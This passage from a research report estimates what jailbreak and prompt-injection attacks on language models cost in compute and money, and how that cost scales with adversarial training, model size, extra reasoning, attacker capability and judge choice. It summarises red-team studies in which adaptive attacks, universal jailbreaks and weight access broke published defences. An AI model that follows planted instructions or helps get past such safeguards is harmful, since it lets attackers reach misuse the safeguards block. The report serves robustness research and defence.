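For the largest Pythia model, the five rounds used between 30,000 and 42,000 attack steps, depending on exactly when the schedule starts. An attacker using 128 steps per input would match that after about 240 to 325 inputs. For the smallest model, with its 60 rounds, the figure is about 3,400. (These counts leave out the training itself, which takes much less computation than finding the attacked examples.)

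This break-even number grows as the defence cost raised to the power 1 − s. If s = 0.5, a developer who spends 100 times more makes each attack ten times as expensive, but an attacker who matches the developer's budget can afford to attack ten times as many targets.

An attacker who needs one particular input to work needs more computation than the plot shows. Raising the chance of success from 2% to 50% takes 49 times the computation if a = 1, and 2,400 times if a = 0.5. An attacker who will accept success on any input can instead spread the computation over many inputs and expect about one in fifty to work.

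The comparison changes if one attack works on many targets. The attacker then pays for the search once, just as the developer pays for the defense once, and each further use costs almost nothing. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak can therefore be more informative than the cost per request.

Attackers can also search for attacks on a smaller model and reuse them on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on one with 8 billion, which saved a lot of computation. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so more searching on the small model would have helped little.

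### The cheapest attack sets the price

A classifier's defence may hold up well against an attack that uses a lot of computation while one that uses little still works. To compare attacks fairly, Ehghaghi and colleagues draw risk-compute curves. For each number of attack steps, the curve plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far against the average computation spent per request. Each attack stops when it succeeds, so easy requests add little to the average.

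The researchers applied three attacks to Qwen2.5 chatbots of different sizes. One uses the chatbot's internal calculations, one has a second model revise each failed attempt, and one uses ready-made templates. The table gives the average computation, in trillions of FLOP, at which each attack had succeeded on half the requests.

| Model size (parameters) | Internal access | Revised attempts | Templates |
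|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 174 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 400 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

Increasing the model size about 15-fold made the most compute-intensive attack use 20 times as much compute. Most of that increase comes from the compute per step, which is nearly proportional to model size. The larger model was also somewhat harder to break, with attack success within ten steps falling from 99% to 73%.

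Real attackers will usually choose the template attack, whose cost rose only 2.8 times, or roughly as the 0.4 power of model size. The attacker's minimum cost therefore grew much more slowly than the developer's cost of running the model. The template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests against the largest model.

More safety training doesn't always increase the compute an attack needs either. For Tulu 3, a family of open models released at several stages of training, the template attack needed 9 trillion FLOP against the base model and 52 trillion after the first stage of further training. The figure then fell to 41 and 26 trillion after the next two stages, although the developer had spent more each time.

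The template and revision attacks needed more compute against a version of another model, Qwen3-4B, trained specifically for safety than against the ordinary version. But the internal-access attack, which never broke half the requests on the ordinary version, did so on the safety-trained one at 189 trillion FLOP. The compute that the template attack needed against the safety-trained version varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so an average can hide a weak category. All these tests allowed at most ten steps, and none of the attacks adapted to the defence, so a determined attacker might need less compute.

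### Paying for defence with every answer

Developers can also use more computation when the model answers, by letting a reasoning model work through a problem for longer before it replies. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. They varied both the attacker's budget and the amount of reasoning, and did no adversarial training for the tasks.

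When a task had a clear right answer, as with arithmetic questions or web pages containing planted misleading instructions, more reasoning usually pushed attack success towards zero at any given attack budget. More reasoning also helped against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, but it did little against an automated attacker that could reword harmful requests freely. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous policies, since a reworded request may no longer clearly break a rule.

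The gains against human attackers were smaller. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the averages for the three levels in between were all close to 16. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts.

At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses that used the most computation than on typical ones. The model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, and an attacker might learn to cause them.

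*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in open models. Raising QwQ-32B's reasoning limit from 100 tokens to 16,000 increased the share of planted instructions it ignored from about 35% to 75%. This 160-fold increase in the limit cut the attacker's odds of success by a factor of about 5.6. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed.

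The benefit can reverse if attackers see the reasoning. For one model with 14 billion parameters, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. This is partly because each extra token, like each extra attempt, is another chance to reveal what the attacker wants. A leak in the reasoning matters most when the attacker is after a secret, and less when the attacker needs a harmful final answer.

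For images, the benefit of extra reasoning seems to depend on earlier spending on adversarial training. In the OpenAI experiments, more reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks using altered images only from 46% to 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested one possible explanation, that a model can't follow its safety instructions if the attack has already distorted what it perceives. The researchers told three related models to ignore text planted in an image, then attacked the images. The instruction clearly helped the model with the most adversarial training, made almost no difference to the one with a moderate amount, and made the one with none easier to break. Reasoning may therefore add to the value of adversarial training without replacing it, in which case the developer has to pay for both.

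Results from 2026 still point both ways:

- In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the share of safe responses from GPT-oss-120b, an open model, rose from 7% to 60% and then 76% as reasoning effort increased. The harmful intent had to be pieced together from a long text, which gives reasoning an obvious use.
- *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found the opposite under a different set of attacks. Its measure of lost robustness climbed to 20.8% at 2,048 tokens of reasoning and 33.1% at 4,096.
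- *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested attacks that plant false material in a model's records. Moving from no reasoning to a low level cut success from 35% to 17%. Low-effort answers took about 1.8 seconds, while a version that skips reasoning took less than 0.2.

Unlike the cost of adversarial training, these costs recur with every query. If one query in a million is an attack, a developer who applies longer reasoning to everything pays for it a million times to make one attack harder. Some of that spending also improves ordinary answers, so not all of it is a cost of defence. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more reasoning where the stakes are high, which would cost less if the developer can identify those queries.

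### Attackers get better models too

Computation isn't the only resource that grows. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, set AI attackers against AI targets in more than 600 pairings and asked how success depends on the difference in their general ability. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, and defined the gap as

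δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). For each target, they took the best of four attacks, with up to 25 attempts on each of 50 requests, and fitted

logit(attack success rate) = k·δ + b

The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. An attacker whose score equals the target's should therefore succeed on about 31% of requests. The success rate falls quickly once the target is more capable than the attacker. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets also predicted results fairly well for more capable commercial models.

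Panfilov and colleagues used the median curve to forecast the success of a human attacker, who they assumed would score 89.8% on the benchmark. The formula gives about 30% success against a target that scores 90%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 0.7% against one that scores 99%. The last figure is too small for the experiment to have measured, because one success in 50 requests is 2%. The forecast also becomes very sensitive to benchmark scores near the top of the scale, where a few errors in the answer key could substantially change the gap between attacker and target.

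A model's general ability is a rough predictor of how well it resists attack. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of their safety training. Stronger attack methods moved the curve in the attacker's favour. Human attackers also learn from each success and can reuse a trick on other requests, which a fixed exam score doesn't capture.

The forecast of declining success assumes that the attacker's model doesn't improve. If attackers use AI models that improve at the same rate as their targets, the capability gap stays constant and so does the predicted success rate. For a system already in use, the gap shifts in the attacker's favor each time a stronger open model appears. Against a target that scores 60%, the median curve gives 31% success for an attacker that also scores 60%, and 71% for one that scores 80%.

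## What happens to the forecast when the attack, the defence or the scoring changes?

Even a curve that fits its data perfectly can forecast a cost that is wrong by a factor of thirty or more. The curve describes one attack on one defence, under one threat model and one scoring method, and changing any of these produces a different curve.

In the log-odds formula of Howe and colleagues, a is the slope of the attacker's curve and b is its height. If a new attack multiplies the odds of success by ten at every level of computation, b rises by 1 and the attacker needs 10^(1/a) times less computation for any given success rate. That is a tenth of the original computation if a = 1, and a hundredth if a = 0.5. The same improvement in odds therefore reduces the computation needed by a larger factor when the curve is flatter.

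### Attacks designed for the defence

The largest shifts on record come from retesting old defences with new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences for language models. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks with small budgets, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The retests used large budgets and attacks that adapt to the defence, and success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12.

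A standard benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that add reminders or markers to the model's instructions, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with an adaptive one. The most resistant of the four filters that screen text for attacks still failed 71% of the time.

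Going from 2% to 96% multiplies the odds of success by about 1,200. On the original attack's curve, that would take about 1,200 times as much computation if a = 1, or 1.4 million times as much if a = 0.5. However, some of the rise probably came from using more computation, which moves the attacker along a curve without shifting it. Nasr and colleagues can't separate the two effects because they were testing whether each defence could be broken at all and did not try to measure how much computation it took.

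Their automated attacks weren't the strongest possible either. On a subset of the tests, one automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers together broke every scenario. The human attackers came from a competition with more than 500 participants, so this compares one program with the combined efforts of many people.

Changing one setting of an attack can also move the curve a long way. Biroli ran an attack at six strengths against one small model, using the same 100 requests each time. At the weakest setting, a typical request took about 870 attempts per success. Raising the strength by a quarter cut that to about 150, and at the strongest setting it was about 24. A developer who tested only the weakest setting would have overestimated the number of attempts needed at the strongest about 36-fold.

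Robust image classifiers have held up much better against new attacks. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier by only two percentage points from the figure they had reported. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to the training method. Models trained on a fixed set of attacks soon fail against new ones, whereas models trained on new attacks found throughout training become more robust, at least to that kind of attack. But where the CIFAR-10 curve is nearly flat, even a two-point drop in accuracy can change a cost forecast by orders of magnitude.

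### Attacks from a different direction

Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against an attack that adds text to the end of the input, then changed the attack to test how well the robustness carried over.

| Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Same attack, 128 steps instead of at most 64 | Robustness carried over at every model size |
| A different, weaker attack | Robustness carried over at every model size |
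| Same attack, text inserted 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving |
| Same attack, text placed at the start | No model size reliably resisted it |

The classifiers had therefore learned something that depended on where the text appeared. Results for inserted text also varied with the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model resisted the attack when spotting spam, but not on the harder task of judging which conversation was less harmful.

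Each attack step takes much more compute when the text is placed at the start, so the team ran that test with only one random seed, which makes the result less certain. An attacker would need the same extra compute, which would offset some of the advantage.

Training on a weak attack gave little protection against a strong one. Training Pythia models on random strings lowered the stronger attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less.

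These results affect forecasts based on the slope s, which links the attacker's cost to the defender's spending. If robustness only partly carries over to a new kind of attack, s is smaller for that attack. With s = 0.1, making the attack ten times as expensive takes ten billion times as much defence spending, and with s = 0 no amount of spending is enough. A curve measured only on text added at the end can't show which case applies to text added at the start.

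The attacker's knowledge and access are also part of the threat model. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested runs the model twice and compares the two sets of actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it, a sixfold increase in the odds of success.

Access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, makes a larger difference. Davies (2025), who leads the team that attacks models at the UK AI Security Institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that models with published weights are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. According to the institute, anyone with the weights can switch off the surrounding filters and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't fix the weakness afterwards. A cost measured through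 a company's own service therefore doesn't apply to a model whose weights are public.

### New safeguards

Adding a new kind of safeguard can increase the effort an attack requires far more than putting more resources into an old one. In the institute's clearest example, its experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak one leading model and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak another released six months later. They could use a publicly known weakness against the first model but needed a new attack for the second. The institute credits several companies' extra layers of protection, including better safety training and real-time monitoring, and their faster fixes for reported jailbreaks.

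The trends in the previous section give a rough idea of how much scaling alone would take to raise the attacker's cost 40-fold.

| Method | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| More adversarial training, slope s = 0.75 | 140 times |
| More adversarial training, slope s = 0.5 | 1,600 times |
| A larger model, against the template attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested | 10,000 times |

This comparison is loose because the slopes are illustrative values for classifiers, the template attack's trend comes from a much smaller range of model sizes, and the institute measured people's time instead of FLOP. But the institute also concludes that a model's resistance depends mostly on the effort its developer puts into safeguards rather than on its general ability.

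The factor of 40 is poorly measured because it comes from one search on each model. If search times vary as much as the wait for a first success in a long run of independent attempts, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The second model was probably harder to break, but two searches give only a very rough estimate of how much harder.

The improvement also applied only to certain kinds of request. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Some safeguards cover only one category of misuse, so the forecast cost depends on what the attacker wants.

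If the attack time had kept growing 40-fold every six months, breaking the next model would have taken about 280 hours and the one after that more than 11,000. The 2026 figures are much lower. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that getting hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT took about six hours, probably in the same test.

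The results for GPT-5.6 were similar. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI had already run automated searches for jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip, according to the news site Forkast.

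The 2026 tests covered hacking, whereas the earlier pair covered biological misuse, so the 2026 results don't show that safeguards have stopped improving. They are still a good reason to treat the 40-fold increase as a one-time jump from new safeguards rather than a growth rate to extrapolate.

A published attack time may apply to a version that is no longer in use, because developers fix safeguards after attacks are reported. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute reported its jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks reported before release, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

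### Who decides what counts as a success

Measured attack success also depends on the judge. Researchers usually use another AI model to judge the answers, because a large test can produce millions of them. Biroli had two such judges, Granite and HarmBench, score the same answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts.

| | Granite (lenient) | HarmBench (strict) | Both agree |
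|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers flagged as harmful | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Share of flags confirmed by hand | 14% | 79% | 88% |
| Attempts per success on a typical request | 22 | 690 | 1,900 |
| Attempts per request to break 95% of requests | 85 | 5,300 | 20,000 |

The last two rows follow from the log-normal law that Biroli fitted under each way of scoring. Switching from the lenient judge to the strict one, with the same model, attack and answers, raises the forecast for a typical request about 32-fold. The forecast for breaking 95% of requests rises more, about 63-fold, because the requests also appear to vary more in difficulty under the strict judge.

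The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. With Granite as the judge, a typical request takes nearly four times as many attempts against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as against the 3B model, but with HarmBench, the 3B model takes about 1.6 times as many as the 7B. The difference between the two judges' results is several times larger than the statistical error of the fits.

False alarms matter most on the hardest requests, which determine the far end of the survival curve. Biroli checked 97 answers that only Granite had flagged, all to the 20 hardest requests, and found only two harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these requests. At that rate, a request that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 76% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts.

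Biroli estimated a single false-alarm rate for the judge across all requests and corrected for it, and the fitted constants barely changed. A single rate can't describe errors concentrated on particular requests.

The forecast based on the strict judge, HarmBench, isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because HarmBench misses many harmful answers. It caught only about 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, compared with 85% for Granite.

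Biroli labelled 96 answers that both judges had passed and found that three were harmful. Both judges passed 3.8 million of the 4 million answers in that run. If 3% of those were harmful, that would be about 120,000 harmful answers, four times the number among the flagged answers. The overall share of harmful answers would then be about 3.7%, close to Granite's total of 4.4%, even though most of Granite's individual flags were wrong. HarmBench's count would be too low by a factor of about 13. The 95% interval for the 3% figure runs from 1% to 9%, and even at 1%, the harmful answers that both judges missed would outnumber the harmful answers that either judge flagged. A larger audit should therefore include many more unflagged answers.

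An attack can make the scoring less accurate. Nasr and colleagues warn that AI judges can be fooled like any other model, so an automated attack that searches for high scores may exploit the judge's mistakes. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Conditional forecasts and one-sided limits

A curve can still support a cost forecast that assumes the attack, defence, threat model and scoring stay the same. Biroli's law, for example, extrapolated well under all three ways of scoring, although its constants differed greatly between them. Such forecasts are useful for comparing models under the same test, provided the ranking doesn't depend on the judge.

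The attacker's true cost is the least money or computation that any working attack needs, whether or not anyone has found that attack. The amount used by a successful attack is therefore only an upper limit on the true cost. Discovering another attack can lower this limit but never raise it, as long as the model and its safeguards stay the same.

A failed attack sets no lower limit on the computation needed to break a defence. Nasr and colleagues likewise note that testing can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is robust. Establishing a lower limit would take an argument that covers every possible attack, as in cryptography, where breaking a system can require more computation than anyone could obtain. Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it in a day.

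The AI Security Leaderboard gives a lower bound of about $14,000 for the cost of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the two models its toolkit failed to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says this figure applies only to the attacks in the test, which deliberately left out some known ones. For some models, an expert's knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. If successful attacks are ten times as common among those tried, finding one should take about a tenth of the effort.

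People using other methods did find jailbreaks for both models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, and an alleged narrower one for Claude Fable 5. The article doesn't give their costs, so these jailbreaks don't prove that the true cost is below $14,000. But some of the attacks found on GPT-5.6 before its release took only hours, and at a few hundred dollars an hour they could easily have cost less than that.

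A successful attack sets an upper limit on an attacker's cost only if the judge scored the success correctly and the attacker has the same access and skills as the tester. A cost extrapolated from small budgets remains an estimate of that limit until someone runs the attack at the extrapolated budget and it succeeds.

The defender's curve gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the computation needed for robustness. A stronger attack would lower the measured accuracy, so reaching the target would take more computation than forecast, while a better training method would reduce the computation needed.

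## How is a forecast in computation turned into money and dates?

A forecaster converts compute into dollars by dividing the number of operations in the training run by a chip's speed to get GPU-hours, then multiplying by a rental price. The forecast of 10^30 FLOP for human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 comes to roughly $2 trillion to $4 trillion at late-2026 prices, and the conversion could be wrong by a factor of ten. The date when someone could afford it is much less certain because it depends on how fast training methods improve, and nobody appears to have measured how much they improve per year for robust training.

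### Counting the operations

Ordinary training takes one forward pass per example, in which the network produces an answer, and one backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, so the total is three forward passes' worth. With a ten-step attack on every example, Bartoldson and colleagues needed 27:

| Part of one training step | Cost in forward passes |
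|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass for the image only | 20 |
| One pass on the clean image, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Two passes, on the clean and attacked images, to calculate the loss | 2 |
| A backward pass through both, to update the parameters | 4 |

Training with an n-step attack takes 2n + 7 forward passes. With a one-step attack, that is nine passes, three times as many as ordinary training.

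The choice of loss matters less. Both groups that made the CIFAR-10 forecasts used TRADES, a loss that compares the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Plain adversarial training uses only the attacked version, which reduces the count to 2n + 3, or 23 for ten steps. By this count, TRADES takes 17% more computation with ten steps and 80% more with one. Debenedetti and colleagues report 8% and 30%, so the two groups' accounting differs in more than how they count backward passes.

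The type of network has a much larger effect. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate training computation as 7,822 operations per parameter per image, while the usual figure for language models is 6 per parameter per token. The attack accounts for a factor of nine of the difference, and the remaining factor of about 145 arises because a WideResNet applies each parameter at many positions in the image. Their estimate was within 1% of the measured count in more than 9,000 observations, but all came from WideResNets, and a different architecture would need its own constant.

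Software bugs can also make the count of operations wrong. The code of Howe and colleagues sometimes missed operations when an evaluation ran on several GPUs. The bug affected only the largest Pythia model, which matters most for extrapolating to larger models. The team could correct the figures because a fixed number of attack steps should take the same share of pretraining computation at every model size, an internal check that most cost forecasts lack.

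The same team had to guess how much text each Qwen2.5 model was trained on, because the developer hadn't published it. They assumed 10.5 trillion tokens for all but the smallest model. If the true figure was 18 trillion, they overstated the attacks' computation as a share of pretraining computation by a factor of 1.7.

Counting only one training run also leaves out the rest of the project. Bartoldson and colleagues used at least seven times as much computation in total as they did on their record-setting model. Debenedetti and colleagues left out the computation for generating synthetic images, reasoning that it was small and that many runs could share the images. That is reasonable for a million images used repeatedly, but less clearly so when a model sees each image only about once, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling experiments. The 10^30 forecast also leaves out the work of inventing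 the perfect image generator it relies on.

### From operations to GPU-hours

The conversion is

GPU-hours = C / (3,600 × peak speed × utilisation)

where C is the number of operations, peak speed is in operations per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed a real run achieves.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 10^30 operations would take 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs, or about 6.6 × 10^11 GPU-hours. Each chip would have to average about 420 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 495 trillion in TF32, the number format they assumed, so their estimate implies about 85% utilisation.

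Real runs are usually slower. The 16-day run by Debenedetti and colleagues used four V100s, an older Nvidia chip. They call the model a WideResNet-76-10, but that isn't among the sizes they list, and they probably meant the 70-16. If so, the run needed about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, and each chip averaged at most 7.6 trillion per second. That is about half the V100's peak in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but only 6% of its peak in the faster 16-bit format. Debenedetti and colleagues don't say which they used.

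Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, is the largest source of error in converting computation into money. At 50% utilisation, the 10^30 FLOP run would take 1.1 × 10^12 H100-hours, and at 6% it would take about eight times as many. Switching from TF32 to 16-bit arithmetic would double the H100's peak speed, provided adversarial training still worked at the lower precision.

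### From GPU-hours to dollars

At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 6.6 × 10^11 GPU-hours would cost $1.3 trillion. Actual prices were higher in October 2026, when an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the total would be $1.8 trillion or $2.3 trillion. If the GPUs ran at half of their peak speed, it would be $3.1 trillion or $4.0 trillion.

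The table converts several runs at half of peak speed and $2.74 an hour.

| Training run | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting WideResNet (73.71%) | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1,600 | $4,300 |
| Ten times that run | 1.4 × 10^22 | 16,000 | $43,000 |
| 88% with perfect data, main fit | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^10 | $37 billion |
| 88% with perfect data, no runs dropped | 6.3 × 10^29 | 7.1 × 10^11 | $1.9 trillion |
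| "Human-level" forecast | 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^12 | $3.1 trillion |

The two rows for 88% differ only in whether the fit adds back a few omitted training runs. Adding them changes the estimated cost by $1.9 trillion, while switching between the two rental prices changes it by less than a third. A run ten times the size of the record holder would be a real test of the forecast and would cost about as much as a new car.

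For comparison, Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1.8 trillion would cover 45 years of spending, and $3.1 trillion would cover 77. If the spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would pass $3.1 trillion a year in a little over three years. This gives more reason to doubt that the growth can continue than to expect a robust image classifier by 2030.

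A rental price also applies only to orders too small to change it. Finishing the run within a year would take 75 million H100s at the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assumed, or 128 million at half of peak speed. Nobody could rent that many at the October price.

Newer hardware doesn't necessarily reduce the bill. The B200, a later Nvidia chip than the H100, had an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is 3.5 times the H100's October price, while the B200's peak speed in TF32 is a little over twice the H100's. The two prices come from different measures, so the comparison is rough. The H100's price rose 4.6% in the 30 days before the October reading, although forecasters often assume that a chip's price falls with age.

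The same conversion gives tiny sums for the language-model experiments. For the largest Pythia classifier, adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute would cost about 64 cents, and an attack with a millionth would cost about 6 cents. The most compute-intensive attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested on a seven-billion-parameter chatbot reached a 50% success rate in less than two seconds of H100 time. Wages and access fees will usually matter more to attackers than computation, so an estimate of an attack's cost based only on FLOP can be far too low.

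### Electricity and carbon

Debenedetti and colleagues calculated electricity use from measurements instead of operation counts. They repeatedly sampled each GPU's power draw during training, took the average, and multiplied it by the training time and the number of GPUs. They multiplied the result by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads, and priced the electricity at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. They estimated carbon emissions with an online calculator, using 566.3 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, based on Google's cloud service in the United States.

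If the four V100s in the 16-day run each drew their rated maximum of 300 watts, the run would use about 730 kilowatt-hours, including the overhead. It would cost $87 in electricity and emit about 410 kilograms of CO2.

These constants come from particular places and years. The overhead factor of 1.58 was the global average for data centres in 2018, and a site with a factor of 1.1 would use 30% less electricity for the same run. A cleaner grid would reduce the carbon estimate proportionally. These changes multiply every estimate by the same amount, so they don't affect the fitted exponent of 0.95 that relates electricity to computation.

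A change of hardware matters more. With the GPU-hours that Bartoldson and colleagues assumed for the 10^30 run and the H100's rated maximum of 700 watts, the same method gives about 730 billion kilowatt-hours, $87 billion and 410 million tonnes of CO2. Each figure is a billion times that of the V100 run, although the computation is 24 billion times as large. Energy per operation falls 24-fold, partly because the chip is newer and partly because the assumed utilisation is optimistic. An energy forecast based only on V100 measurements would not account for this fall.

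Electricity would be only about 5% of the $1.8 trillion rental bill, which already includes it.

### How fast does the required computation fall?

Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for a given result. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the wait until a run of size F shrinks to an affordable size A is

years = log(F/A) / log(r)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that r is about 6 for general AI models. At that rate, the compute needed would fall from 10^30 to 10^26 FLOP in 5.1 years. At the prices above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $310 million.

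To get this estimate, they combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and modelled it as k·ln(F) + b, where F is training computation, k is the benefit of adding more of it, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

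The slope k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in k cause large errors in the rate at which the cost falls, as they do in the robustness forecasts. One Llama family gives a factor of 4 a year and another gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means the cost never falls.

Other estimates also vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a factor of 2 to 6 a year, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60. The second range describes how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to reach an existing level of capability. It is a poor guide here because no classifier has yet reached 90% robust accuracy on this test.

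Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If outside estimates are too high mainly for newer models, studies that rely on them understate the rate of algorithmic progress.

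### Why the general rate may not apply to robust training

There is no published yearly rate of improvement for robust training, but a few results give a rough idea. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the 2023 record about a year later with 20% less training computation, an improvement of 1.25 times. In 2025, Wu and colleagues' smaller vision transformer slightly beat the 2023 record with about half the computation, an improvement of roughly 1.4 times a year. The table applies these rates and the general ones to the 10^30 forecast. Its last column uses 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about the size of the largest robust CIFAR-10 run.

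| Yearly factor | Basis | Years to reach 10^26 | Years to reach 2 × 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Robust classifiers, 2023 to 2024 | 41 | 90 |
| 1.4 | Robust classifiers, 2023 to 2025 | 27 | 58 |
| 2 | Low end in *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 13 | 29 |
| 6 | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 5 | 11 |
| 60 | High end in the MIRI post | 2 | 5 |

The first two rows each compare only two models, so they can't establish a trend. Progress in robust training has also come in jumps, and the rate would be far higher if it included the jump that led to the 2023 record.

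The rate of efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains in language models between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales. Wu and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues have tried versions of these changes on robust classifiers and gained little, possibly because their runs were small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

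If robust training works the same way, a very large run could be more efficient than we would predict from today's small experiments. But someone would have to pay for larger runs to get those gains. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year, whereas the record robust classifiers of 2024 and 2025 used about the same amount as each other. Assuming that budgets for robust classifiers will grow as fast as those for language models would wrongly shorten the predicted wait.

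All these dates also assume that better algorithms reduce the computation needed without changing the rest of the curve. Human-level accuracy is slightly above the maximum the formula allows, so efficiency gains of this kind would never reach it. Lowering the irreducible loss would help much more. A reduction from 0.48 to 0.47 would cut the computation forecast for 88% accuracy about 20-fold, as much as 20 months of progress at sixfold per year.

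## How does this compare with forecasting the growth of AI capabilities?

Forecasts of the loss a language model reaches in its initial training have a much better record than any robustness forecast. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. Forecasts of a model's capabilities are much less reliable, and some fail for the same reasons as the robustness forecasts.

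### Scaling laws for loss

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how these predictions are scored. The score, called the pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 0.99 means that the correct token typically had a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

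To forecast the loss, researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula, and extend it to a larger budget. The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

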